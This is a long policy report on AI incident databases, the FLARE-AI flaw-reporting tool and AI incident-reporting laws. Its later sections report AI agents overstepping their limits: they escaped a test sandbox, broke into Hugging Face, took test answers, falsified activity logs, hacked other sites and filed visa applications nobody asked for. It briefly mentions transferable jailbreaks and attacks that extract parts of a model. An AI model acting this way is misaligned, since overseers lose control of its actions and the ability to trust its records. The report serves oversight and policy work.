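*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 AI incidents involving privacy or ethics, found that both developers and users report too few incidents.

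Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent spectacular cases and those from rich countries, famous companies and English-language media. It probably misses harm to marginalised people, failures inside private organisations and damage that looks like ordinary administration. The guide therefore warns researchers not to treat the number of recorded incidents as a rate of harm, or a lack of them as proof of safety.

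To fill these gaps, the database would need direct reports from hospitals, benefits advisers and people who speak other languages, and editors who could check those reports without waiting for an article. Better editing cannot fill the gaps, because nobody has submitted the missing cases.

### Three ways to save editors' time

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository relies on volunteers. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, so its volunteers can list something like the checkpoint system without first deciding whether it has harmed anyone. But the repository draws on public sources similar to those of the AI Incident Database, according to Paeth and colleagues, so more volunteers would not remove the bias towards news.

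No error rate for AIAAIC's volunteers appears to be public, but experience elsewhere suggests that they would often disagree. When annotators labelled the harms in the AI Incident Database, better definitions and examples reduced their disagreements but did not end them. Paeth and colleagues attribute this partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated much more of the work. Its AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find and label events in news articles. It added about 330 incidents a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. By early December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

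The monitor's number is larger partly because it includes hazards. For example, the OECD's software labelled the funding of AI-enabled weapons a hazard because the weapons could plausibly lead to injury or death. The editors of the AI Incident Database would probably call this an issue at most. The monitor publishes an AI-written reason for each label, which helps readers check individual decisions. But a wrong label can still come with a plausible reason, and there seems to be no public error rate for the monitor as a whole.

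The monitor can find a local story that two busy editors would miss, but it only detects harm that journalists have covered, and its totals depend on how much they write about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

The AI Incident Tracker, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses language models to classify incidents by severity, cause and type of risk after the database's editors have accepted them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The experts first worked separately, then settled their differences to produce an agreed answer to compare with the models' answers.

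The experts did not agree very well with each other. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.31 out of 1 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. On the level of risk, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' joint answer less often than chance would predict. After MIT clarified its instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement with each other on all five classifications.

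That result is weaker than it sounds because MIT tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. The sample is also very small. A model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. MIT acknowledges these limits and plans a larger test that includes incidents it has not used to write the instructions.

The comparison also favours the models. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time and never make the same mistake. They will agree in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8). If their joint answer is always correct, a model that is right 70% of the time will match it in 70% of cases. The model would then seem to beat the experts despite being less accurate than either.

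The models may be good enough to spot broad trends, and newer ones are probably better. But the trends they find will reflect the gaps in the database. MIT's tracker labels about half of incidents as intentional, which may reflect journalists' interest in scams and fake videos as much as how AI causes harm.

MIT's test also did not cover the decision that created the backlog, which is whether to accept a submission as a new incident. The editors had already accepted all ten incidents, so the results do not show whether a model can tell an incident from an issue or spot a duplicate. The editors could run a model on a few hundred old submissions, including rejected ones, and compare its decisions with their own. If it did well, it could suggest decisions and point to the supporting passages, and the editors could spend the time saved on witnesses' reports that no article supports.

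### Whether a listing brings a response

The editors' workflow ends with publication. They can later attach a response to an incident, such as a recall, a fine or an apology, but an attached response does not show that the listing caused it. A company might have acted because of the original news story or a lawsuit.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for public acknowledgement of AI incidents in companies' regulatory filings. They matched 307 of the incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 with 21 companies listed on US stock exchanges. They then searched the annual, quarterly and special reports that each company filed with the US securities regulator in the 12 months after the incident.

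| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies identified only 4 of the 307 incidents, or at most 7 if legal consequences count. Most filings discussed AI risks in general, but the general language matched both the technology and the harm in the incident in only 84 of the 278 cases.

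US companies must tell investors about an event only if it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A single false answer from a chatbot will rarely qualify for a company the size of Alphabet, even if it seriously harms someone. Two of the four incidents that companies did identify came with large costs. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving car company, Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that the other companies did not necessarily break any rule.

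The overall pattern is more certain than the exact number. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents to look for disclosures their searches had missed, and found none. But only 20 of these came from the 278 with general language, so that group could still contain almost 40 missed disclosures. Even then, about 85% of the incidents would have gone unmentioned. The pattern also holds without the five companies with the most incidents, as the other companies failed to disclose 92.5% of the remaining cases.

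The study does not establish whether companies respond to incidents, because a company can repair a chatbot without telling its investors. A mention in a filing also would not prove that the database had an effect. Zillow, for example, would have had to report its losses anyway.

The editors could find out more directly by sending a short notice to the companies involved in a random half of new incidents. Three months later, someone who didn't know which companies had received a notice could check for a reply, a correction or a change to the product. At eleven incidents a week, the editors would send five or six notices. The experiment should exclude urgent dangers, because the editors ought to pass those on every time.

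## FLARE-AI: sending one report to many recipients

An editor of the AI Incident Database who wants to notify a company about an incident usually knows which one to contact. Knowing where to report is harder for a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models. For example, a prompt that gets one chatbot to ignore its safety rules will often work on its competitors too. Researchers who found such flaws have asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often to use several channels, each with its own form.

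According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a careful researcher who finds an AI flaw might want to report it to a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms could take a day or more. Many people instead post the triggering prompt on social media, where attackers can read it too. Others tell one company, which has little reason to warn its competitors.

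FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a website that aims to replace all these forms with one. A reporter describes the flaw once and chooses who receives the report.

### Twelve channels compared

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, security coordinators and public databases. Three accept anonymous reports, nine offer a way to make a report public, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The table shows seven of these channels alongside FLARE-AI.

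| Channel | Required fields | All fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's vulnerability form | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| Google's vulnerability form | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

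Someone who reports a flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC has to fill in at least 30 fields (4 + 5 + 8 + 13), many of them with the same facts. Longer forms don't necessarily collect more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 kinds, while a 29-field form designed by the OECD covers 21.

The count of eight coordinating channels makes cooperation look more common than it is, because it includes any organisation with a process for sharing reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers tell their competitors about flaws. The researchers looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some may have changed since.

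The survey identifies five problems with the design of these channels:

- Reporters have trouble finding the right channel and learning whether their report will stay anonymous or become public.
- Each channel accepts different problems and classifies them in its own way. Google defines four kinds of attack that use prompts, but its vulnerability programme covers only three of them.
- Many forms leave out facts that would speed up triage. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already gone public, which can make a report much more urgent.
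- Recipients rarely pass reports on, and those that do have no common format that software can read.
- Few channels give guidance on evidence that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse material. In the comparison, only the AI Incident Database does so on its form.

### How FLARE-AI works

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the website refuses the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

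The other two answers determine the type of report. A flaw that someone could misuse is a vulnerability if it has not yet caused harm, and a security incident if it has. A flaw that involves no bad intent is a hazard if it has not yet caused harm, and a real-world incident if it has. The nurse who stopped her brother from giving the wrong dose would be reporting a hazard.

The form then shows only the questions that fit that type. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. Those who don't know which model they used, like the nurse, can choose "unknown". If they name a product, the website lists the developer's policies that the flaw may violate.

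The result is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information and how it relates to the others so that software can process it. In a sample report, a researcher describes recovering the final layer of two OpenAI models by sending them carefully chosen queries. The file includes the system's name, a severity rating of high, instructions for repeating the attack and the researcher's plan to publish within 30 days. A recipient's software can use the labels to send the report to the right team. FLARE-AI can also convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC and other organisations use.

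A reporter can download the file and send it manually. Otherwise, the website suggests recipients, such as the developer of the named model, CERT/CC for a security vulnerability, or an incident database if the flaw has harmed someone. The reporter can change the list before sending. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so there is no collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

### Short forms or complete reports

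Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the design. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The others came from security coordinators, incident databases, safety organisations and similar bodies. Some security researchers also tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

People who send reports wanted a short form and warned that too many required fields would put reporters off, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers, for example, asked for a way to find the reporter's conversation in their logs. As a compromise, the form requires six fields and makes the rest optional.

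Requiring only six fields is reasonable, but it leaves some of the work for later. CERT/CC requires 13, more than twice as many, so a reporter who sends it the short version will probably get questions back. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to follow up. But they also made contact details optional, to protect people who fear retaliation. Recipients can't follow up on an anonymous report, so one that lacks an essential fact may be useless.

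Other changes made the form more precise. Reporters now rate severity separately for one person and for society, because a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each one but a lot across millions.

Nearly all the people consulted were professionals, mostly from North America and Europe, so the consultation shows little about whether the nurse could complete the form. The researchers also didn't compare completion rates for the short version and a longer one, or measure how many of the resulting reports a developer could use. Showing fewer questions probably helps people finish, but the size of the effect is unknown.

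### Borrowing from software security

FLARE-AI adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice that software companies have developed over about 30 years. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and only then publishes. Companies that once resented such reports now often pay for them.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that AI needs its own version of coordinated disclosure, partly because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one unwanted email that gets through, but an easy method for getting any email through is well worth reporting. Other errors, surely including a dangerous dose for a toddler, are unacceptable even once. Repairs are different too, since a developer may have to retrain the model instead of correcting a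 line of code. Afterwards, nobody outside the company can reproduce the fault.

Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed that developers state in detail what each model is for and what it should not do. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside those limits, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Hundreds of people tested this approach, including the panel, at the DEF CON security conference in 2024. FLARE-AI accepts a similarly wide range of flaws but has no panel. If a developer tells the nurse that an occasional wrong dose is normal for a chatbot, she cannot appeal within the system.

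*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that outside evaluators submit flaw reports and that developers set up programmes to receive them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) also describes rewards for finding flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would route standardised reports to everyone affected. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre complained that people either emailed flaws to a developer and heard nothing more about them, or shamed the company on social media.

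FLARE-AI does the routing that these researchers had in mind for the center. But it is a website that forwards files and keeps no copies, so it can't call developers and ask why they haven't answered, as a center with its own staff could.

### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Reporting a flaw can mean admitting to breaking a rule. FLARE-AI's sample report mentions that the researcher may have violated OpenAI's terms of service on reverse engineering. An early version of the form had a field called "policy violations", which sounded like a confession. After the consultation, Longpre and colleagues changed it to "potential policy violations".

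A company can still sue despite better wording, so researchers have asked for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. Software security has long needed the same protection. *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* points out that most anti-hacking laws date from before anyone thought of hacking as a way to help. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection for outside evaluators of AI as one of three obstacles to fixing flaws, along with poor reporting habits and too few disclosure programmes.

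Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, not a prosecutor or a competitor whose model has the same flaw. Sending one report to many recipients could put a researcher at risk if a developer's promise covers only those who report to it privately and wait for a repair. FLARE-AI would be safer to use if its list of recipients showed each developer's terms. Software researchers already have a free tool that finds the right contact for a product and shows whether a safe harbour applies.

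The right time to tell others also depends on the flaw. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the AI evaluator Transluce generally tells developers about serious security vulnerabilities before it publishes. It treats most unwanted model behaviour as a separate category, partly to preserve its freedom to publish research. A researcher using FLARE-AI might send a security flaw to the developers first and to the databases weeks later, but would have little reason to keep a wrong dose secret from anyone.

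The nurse only read an answer on her brother's phone, so she needs less protection. Safe harbours matter more for people who provoke failures on purpose, because these people are often the ones who find a flaw before it hurts anybody.

### Many recipients and no owner

FLARE-AI makes it easier to report a flaw and easier for organisations to exchange reports. It also makes sending a worthless report to ten organisations as easy as sending it to one, and curl's experience shows how quickly low-effort reports can overwhelm a small team. Security researchers warned during the consultation that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested using software that compares the meaning of reports to detect these. But since FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports, each recipient may have to look for duplicates separately.

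Each developer has to test its own model anyway, but the coordinators and databases could waste a lot of time all checking the same report, as the five databases in the earlier example would if they didn't divide the work.

When a report goes to ten recipients, each may assume that another is dealing with it, just as each witness to an insult in League of Legends may leave the reporting to someone else.

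Extra recipients can still help. Suppose an organisation acts on 90% of valid reports when it knows that it is the only recipient. If ten organisations receive each report and decide independently, each needs to act on only about 21% of them for at least one to act on 90%. But they may not decide independently. The others might all assume that CERT/CC has taken the case, and then none of them would act.

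One active recipient may not be enough either. If four developers' models have the flaw, each developer has to repair its own model and can't expect a competitor to do it. The jobs most likely to go undone are those that any recipient could do, such as confirming the flaw, finding which other products have it and replying to the reporter.

The design that Longpre and colleagues describe has no lead recipient and no deadline. Recipients can send status updates to reporters and coordinators, but they have no duty to answer. The only deadline in the sample report is the researcher's own plan to publish within 30 days. That may put some pressure on a developer, but the nurse has no such plan.

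CERT/CC comes closest to a lead recipient. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff will review each report and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a public notice so that companies using the same model learn of the flaw. This could work well for an attack that affects several chatbots, if the reporter includes CERT/CC as a recipient and its staff take the case.

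The nurse's report fits FLARE-AI less well. It describes a hazard, but the automatic routing covers security vulnerabilities, which go to CERT/CC, and actual harms, which go to incident databases. She doesn't know the model, so the website can't suggest a developer. She could pick several recipients herself, but CERT/CC might decide that a wrong dose isn't a security matter, and the AI Incident Database would need a public source. The pharmacy could switch the chatbot off today, but FLARE-AI's recipients are AI developers, security bodies and databases. Several organisations could therefore receive her report without any of them warning the pharmacy.

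OpenAI has proposed a clearer division of responsibility for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that, under OpenAI's five-stage plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. When an AI flaw affects many companies, there is no single maintainer to make that decision, so someone would have to choose a lead for each report.

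Because FLARE-AI is open source, adding a field for the lead recipient would be easy. The lead could have a day to accept a report, or an hour if somebody is in danger, before the software offered it to the next organisation on the list. The reporter would see who had accepted and when to expect an answer. Finding organisations willing to take on this duty would be much harder, since they would need staff for it. FLARE-AI would also have to keep at least a record of which organisation had accepted each report, which would give attackers a little more to steal, though the record could leave out the description of the flaw.

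Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients has a 1% chance of revealing an unfixed vulnerability, the chance that at least one reveals it is almost 10%. Longpre and colleagues plan to reduce this risk by sending the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases.

### Use since the release

Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Anyone could fill in the form and download a report, but the website could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of intended recipients. The team said it was working with developers, coordinators and databases to complete the connections.

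FLARE-AI is well designed, but its main benefits remain untested. There appears to be no public data on how many people have used it, how many reports reached a recipient, how many got an answer, or whether any led to a repair. The paper leaves the system's effect on reporting rates and triage to future research.

The website looked more established in some of the publicity. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) compared it to Downdetector, which compiles users' reports of websites that have stopped working. Downdetector shows the public how many people have reported the same problem, but FLARE-AI's design includes no such central count. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful to developers, but warned that such schemes have to cope with large numbers of minor reports and need the backing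 of credible organisations.

The US government might provide some of that backing. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on a bill, H.R. 9333, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop standards for reporting AI flaws and set up a national database. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw in almost the same way as FLARE-AI. The programme would be voluntary, though, and the bill doesn't require recipients to answer reports. A government database could make reports easier to find and compare, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for acting on them.

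The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none, but progress since then appears slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. NIST would have up to three years after the bill became law to report to Congress on the results.

Other organisations are building their own systems. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, presented SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). The US government has announced a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. Experts said its promises were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces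 deep skepticism, major challenges*). If each new system adds another form, reporters will have to choose among even more channels than the twelve Longpre and colleagues counted. FLARE-AI's common format could prevent this, but only if the new systems accept it.

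## Incident laws: who must report and who must answer

FLARE-AI can deliver a report to a developer but can't make the developer answer it. Legislators have begun to impose duties, mainly on the companies that train the largest AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires some companies to report serious incidents.

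### Who must report, and what counts

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
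- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Bad advice isn't on that list, so if the pharmacy's chatbot gave wrong doses that put 100 toddlers in hospital, its developer would probably have nothing to report in California.

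The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these definitions but shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Illinois has chosen 72 hours and essentially the same definition.

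The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to one person's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A single child's overdose could therefore qualify. The AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

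| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Review the report |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Review the report |
| EU, most powerful models | Their developers | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office | No fixed step |
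| EU, high-risk systems | Their providers | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 if critical infrastructure fails | National authority | Take appropriate measures within seven days |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the rule in the last row of the table sets a deadline for the recipient, and it is not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

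### What a member of the public can expect

Both state laws also require a channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident. The form must have fields for the date, a short description, whether the developer was using the model internally, and why the incident qualifies. The nurse could fill in the first two, but probably not the others.

The offices "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Neither law sets a deadline for the review or requires a reply to the person who filed the report. California's office could leave every public report unread and still comply with the law.

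SB 53 treats employees better, because it requires large developers to answer their reports. A developer must let staff who work on these risks report dangers anonymously within the company, and must send anyone who does so a monthly update on its investigation.

In the EU, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. A chatbot's dangerous answer may not be grounds for a complaint, because it does not necessarily involve a breach of the Act.

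Outsiders will find it hard to check how well the state offices handle incident reports. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests, and even the copies California shares with legislators may have gaps where companies claim trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. These summaries need to include only incidents that the office has reviewed, so readers may not be able to tell what share of reports got a decision.

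New York's office should at least have steadier funding than volunteer services such as IFTAS, because large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must share its running costs. They must also give the office three contacts, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. In California the maximum is $1 million each time.

### The Hugging Face breach

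In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and the agents took answers to the test. No one had told them to do this, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

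Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's staff found evidence in their own logs only on the weekend of 18 July, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had already gone to the FBI, on 20 July and told the public the next day.

A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have changed little here, because OpenAI went public within about three days of finding the evidence. Such a deadline would not have shortened the longer delay before that, the roughly ten days between the agents' escape and OpenAI's discovery that they were its own. The company also missed or failed to act on warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

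Deadlines could have helped more in two other cases that Fischer and Presta describe. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian health statistics website, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

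A reporting deadline applies only if the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't fit any of the first three kinds of critical safety incident.

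Only deception remains, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets all of its conditions. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not trying to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the harm was limited.

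More evidence of deception emerged in late August, after the hearing, when outside investigators reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This supports Arnold and Llerena's complaint that the law requires a developer to know things that often come out only in an investigation, though it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI notified the European AI Office, although Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation, but the state's emergency office had no mandatory report to review.

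Data protection law can fill part of the gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a company that loses control of personal data in the UK or EU may have to report it even when the intruder is an AI agent. That duty falls mainly on the organisation holding the data, so the victim of a breach may have a clearer duty to report than the company whose agents caused it.

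### The US federal process

The federal government became more involved after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's live website. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said all AI companies had an obligation to report and repair such incidents. It named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

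Later that month, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both seem to fit it. The guidance also covers near misses, and the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

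By mid-November the task force had softened its approach, advising agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. The official in charge of the reporting process was still working out common procedures with AI companies. On 3 December, the Justice Department said it would prosecute misconduct involving AI but would not act as a "general regulator", Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

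The federal government has a broader definition than the states but no clear way to enforce it. The two could eventually work together, because both state laws let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules if the state office has approved that standard as equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the standard would be breaking state law, even if the standard began as voluntary guidance.

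### Who investigates

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach. But they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings are valuable, but OpenAI largely decided which questions they could ask.

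*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data for the investigators. The brief also proposes making it easier to trace an agent to whoever was running it, which might have shortened the ten days OpenAI took to recognise its own agents.

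GovAI would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. After an investigation, the developer would have to plan repairs, and somebody would have to check that the developer had made them and share the lessons with other companies. Neither state law requires any of these steps after an incident report.

GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours that give companies some legal protection, to encourage early and candid reports. Researchers want similar promises from developers, but here the developer is the one admitting a mistake. Legislators would need to limit the protection carefully, or a company could report a serious failure mainly to avoid being punished for it.

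Developers can steer an investigation away from awkward questions if they choose and pay the investigators. It would be safer for a regulator to appoint the investigators and charge the developer afterwards.

### Beyond the largest developers

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), J. Nathan Matias, who studies volunteer moderation, and Baobao Zhang summarise their memo to New York State, which proposes broader changes in response to the state's law. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the risk from AI agents, and that better criteria would be how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. A small model that can send payments may need closer attention than a large one that only answers questions.

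They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. New York's law now puts the duty to report on the developer of the pharmacy's model, who may never see the conversation about the painkiller. The pharmacy could see it but has no duty under that law. If the pharmacy ran the chatbot on its own computers, using an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy), the developer would see nothing.

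Matias and Zhang call for common standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows an incident, since neither exists. Without them, one company might count every unauthorised action as an incident while another counts only those that cause damage. They also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, because the law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid it. FLARE-AI's common format could be part of that infrastructure, though it was designed more for reporting flaws than for investigations.

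The memo calls for strong rules to document and minimise conflicts of interest. These would matter for investigations like the one into the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI was under examination and also set the investigation's limits. Matias and Zhang also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. Researchers have no reliable way to prevent this, so an agent's account of an incident needs to be checked against records the agent could not alter.

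Extending the duty to report would greatly increase the number of people who have to comply. Matias and Zhang mention hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools in use by early 2026. If 200,000 tools each produced one report a year, a regulator would receive about 3,850 a week. At half an hour per report, triage would take about 48 people working 40 hours a week. If reporting became easier, triage would have to become faster, or reports from the supply chain could overwhelm the office meant to oversee it.

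### Objections to broader duties

The burden of compliance was one of the reasons New York narrowed its law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer may also have to report the same incident to several governments, with different deadlines, while its engineers are still trying to stop the harm.

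Arnold and Llerena favour broader reporting but take these drawbacks seriously. They suggest that companies file a simple notice at first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident. They also warn that a duty triggered by risk assessments can give companies a reason to assess risks less carefully, unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessments.

A broader duty could also lead to defensive over-reporting, in which companies report almost everything to avoid a fine. Suppose a report costs $10,000 to prepare and the fine for wrongly failing to file one is $1 million. A company that cares only about money would report any event with more than a 1% chance of leading to that fine if left unreported. With a $3 million fine, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%. The office would then have to find the serious cases among many trivial ones, much as the curl team did.

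For now, under-reporting is a bigger problem than over-reporting. The state's definition of an incident is so narrow that, according to Fischer and Presta, no known case of an AI agent breaking out has clearly met it. Over-reporting would become more likely if the law also covered near misses, but a short first notice would limit the work for those who file reports and those who read them. OpenAI opposed a stricter California bill in 2024 but has since called for SB 53 to be stronger, which suggests that a large company could handle somewhat broader reporting.

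It is harder to decide how much of a report to keep secret. A useful report describes which safeguards failed, and an attacker could exploit those details before the company repairs the safeguards. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors could also use a candid report to show what a company knew and when. Companies that fear this may write as little as the law allows. But if nobody outside the office can read the reports, other developers can't learn from them and the public can't tell whether the office acts. A reasonable compromise would be to keep technical details confidential until the safeguards are repaired, then publish a summary that names the cause.

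Requiring basic precautions may also prevent more harm than requiring reports. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent failures during tests came from faulty testing environments, and that companies could have prevented this by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. But reports could show which companies had ignored the standards, and Thallam thinks Congress could plausibly create a reporting system.

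### What the law leaves to volunteers

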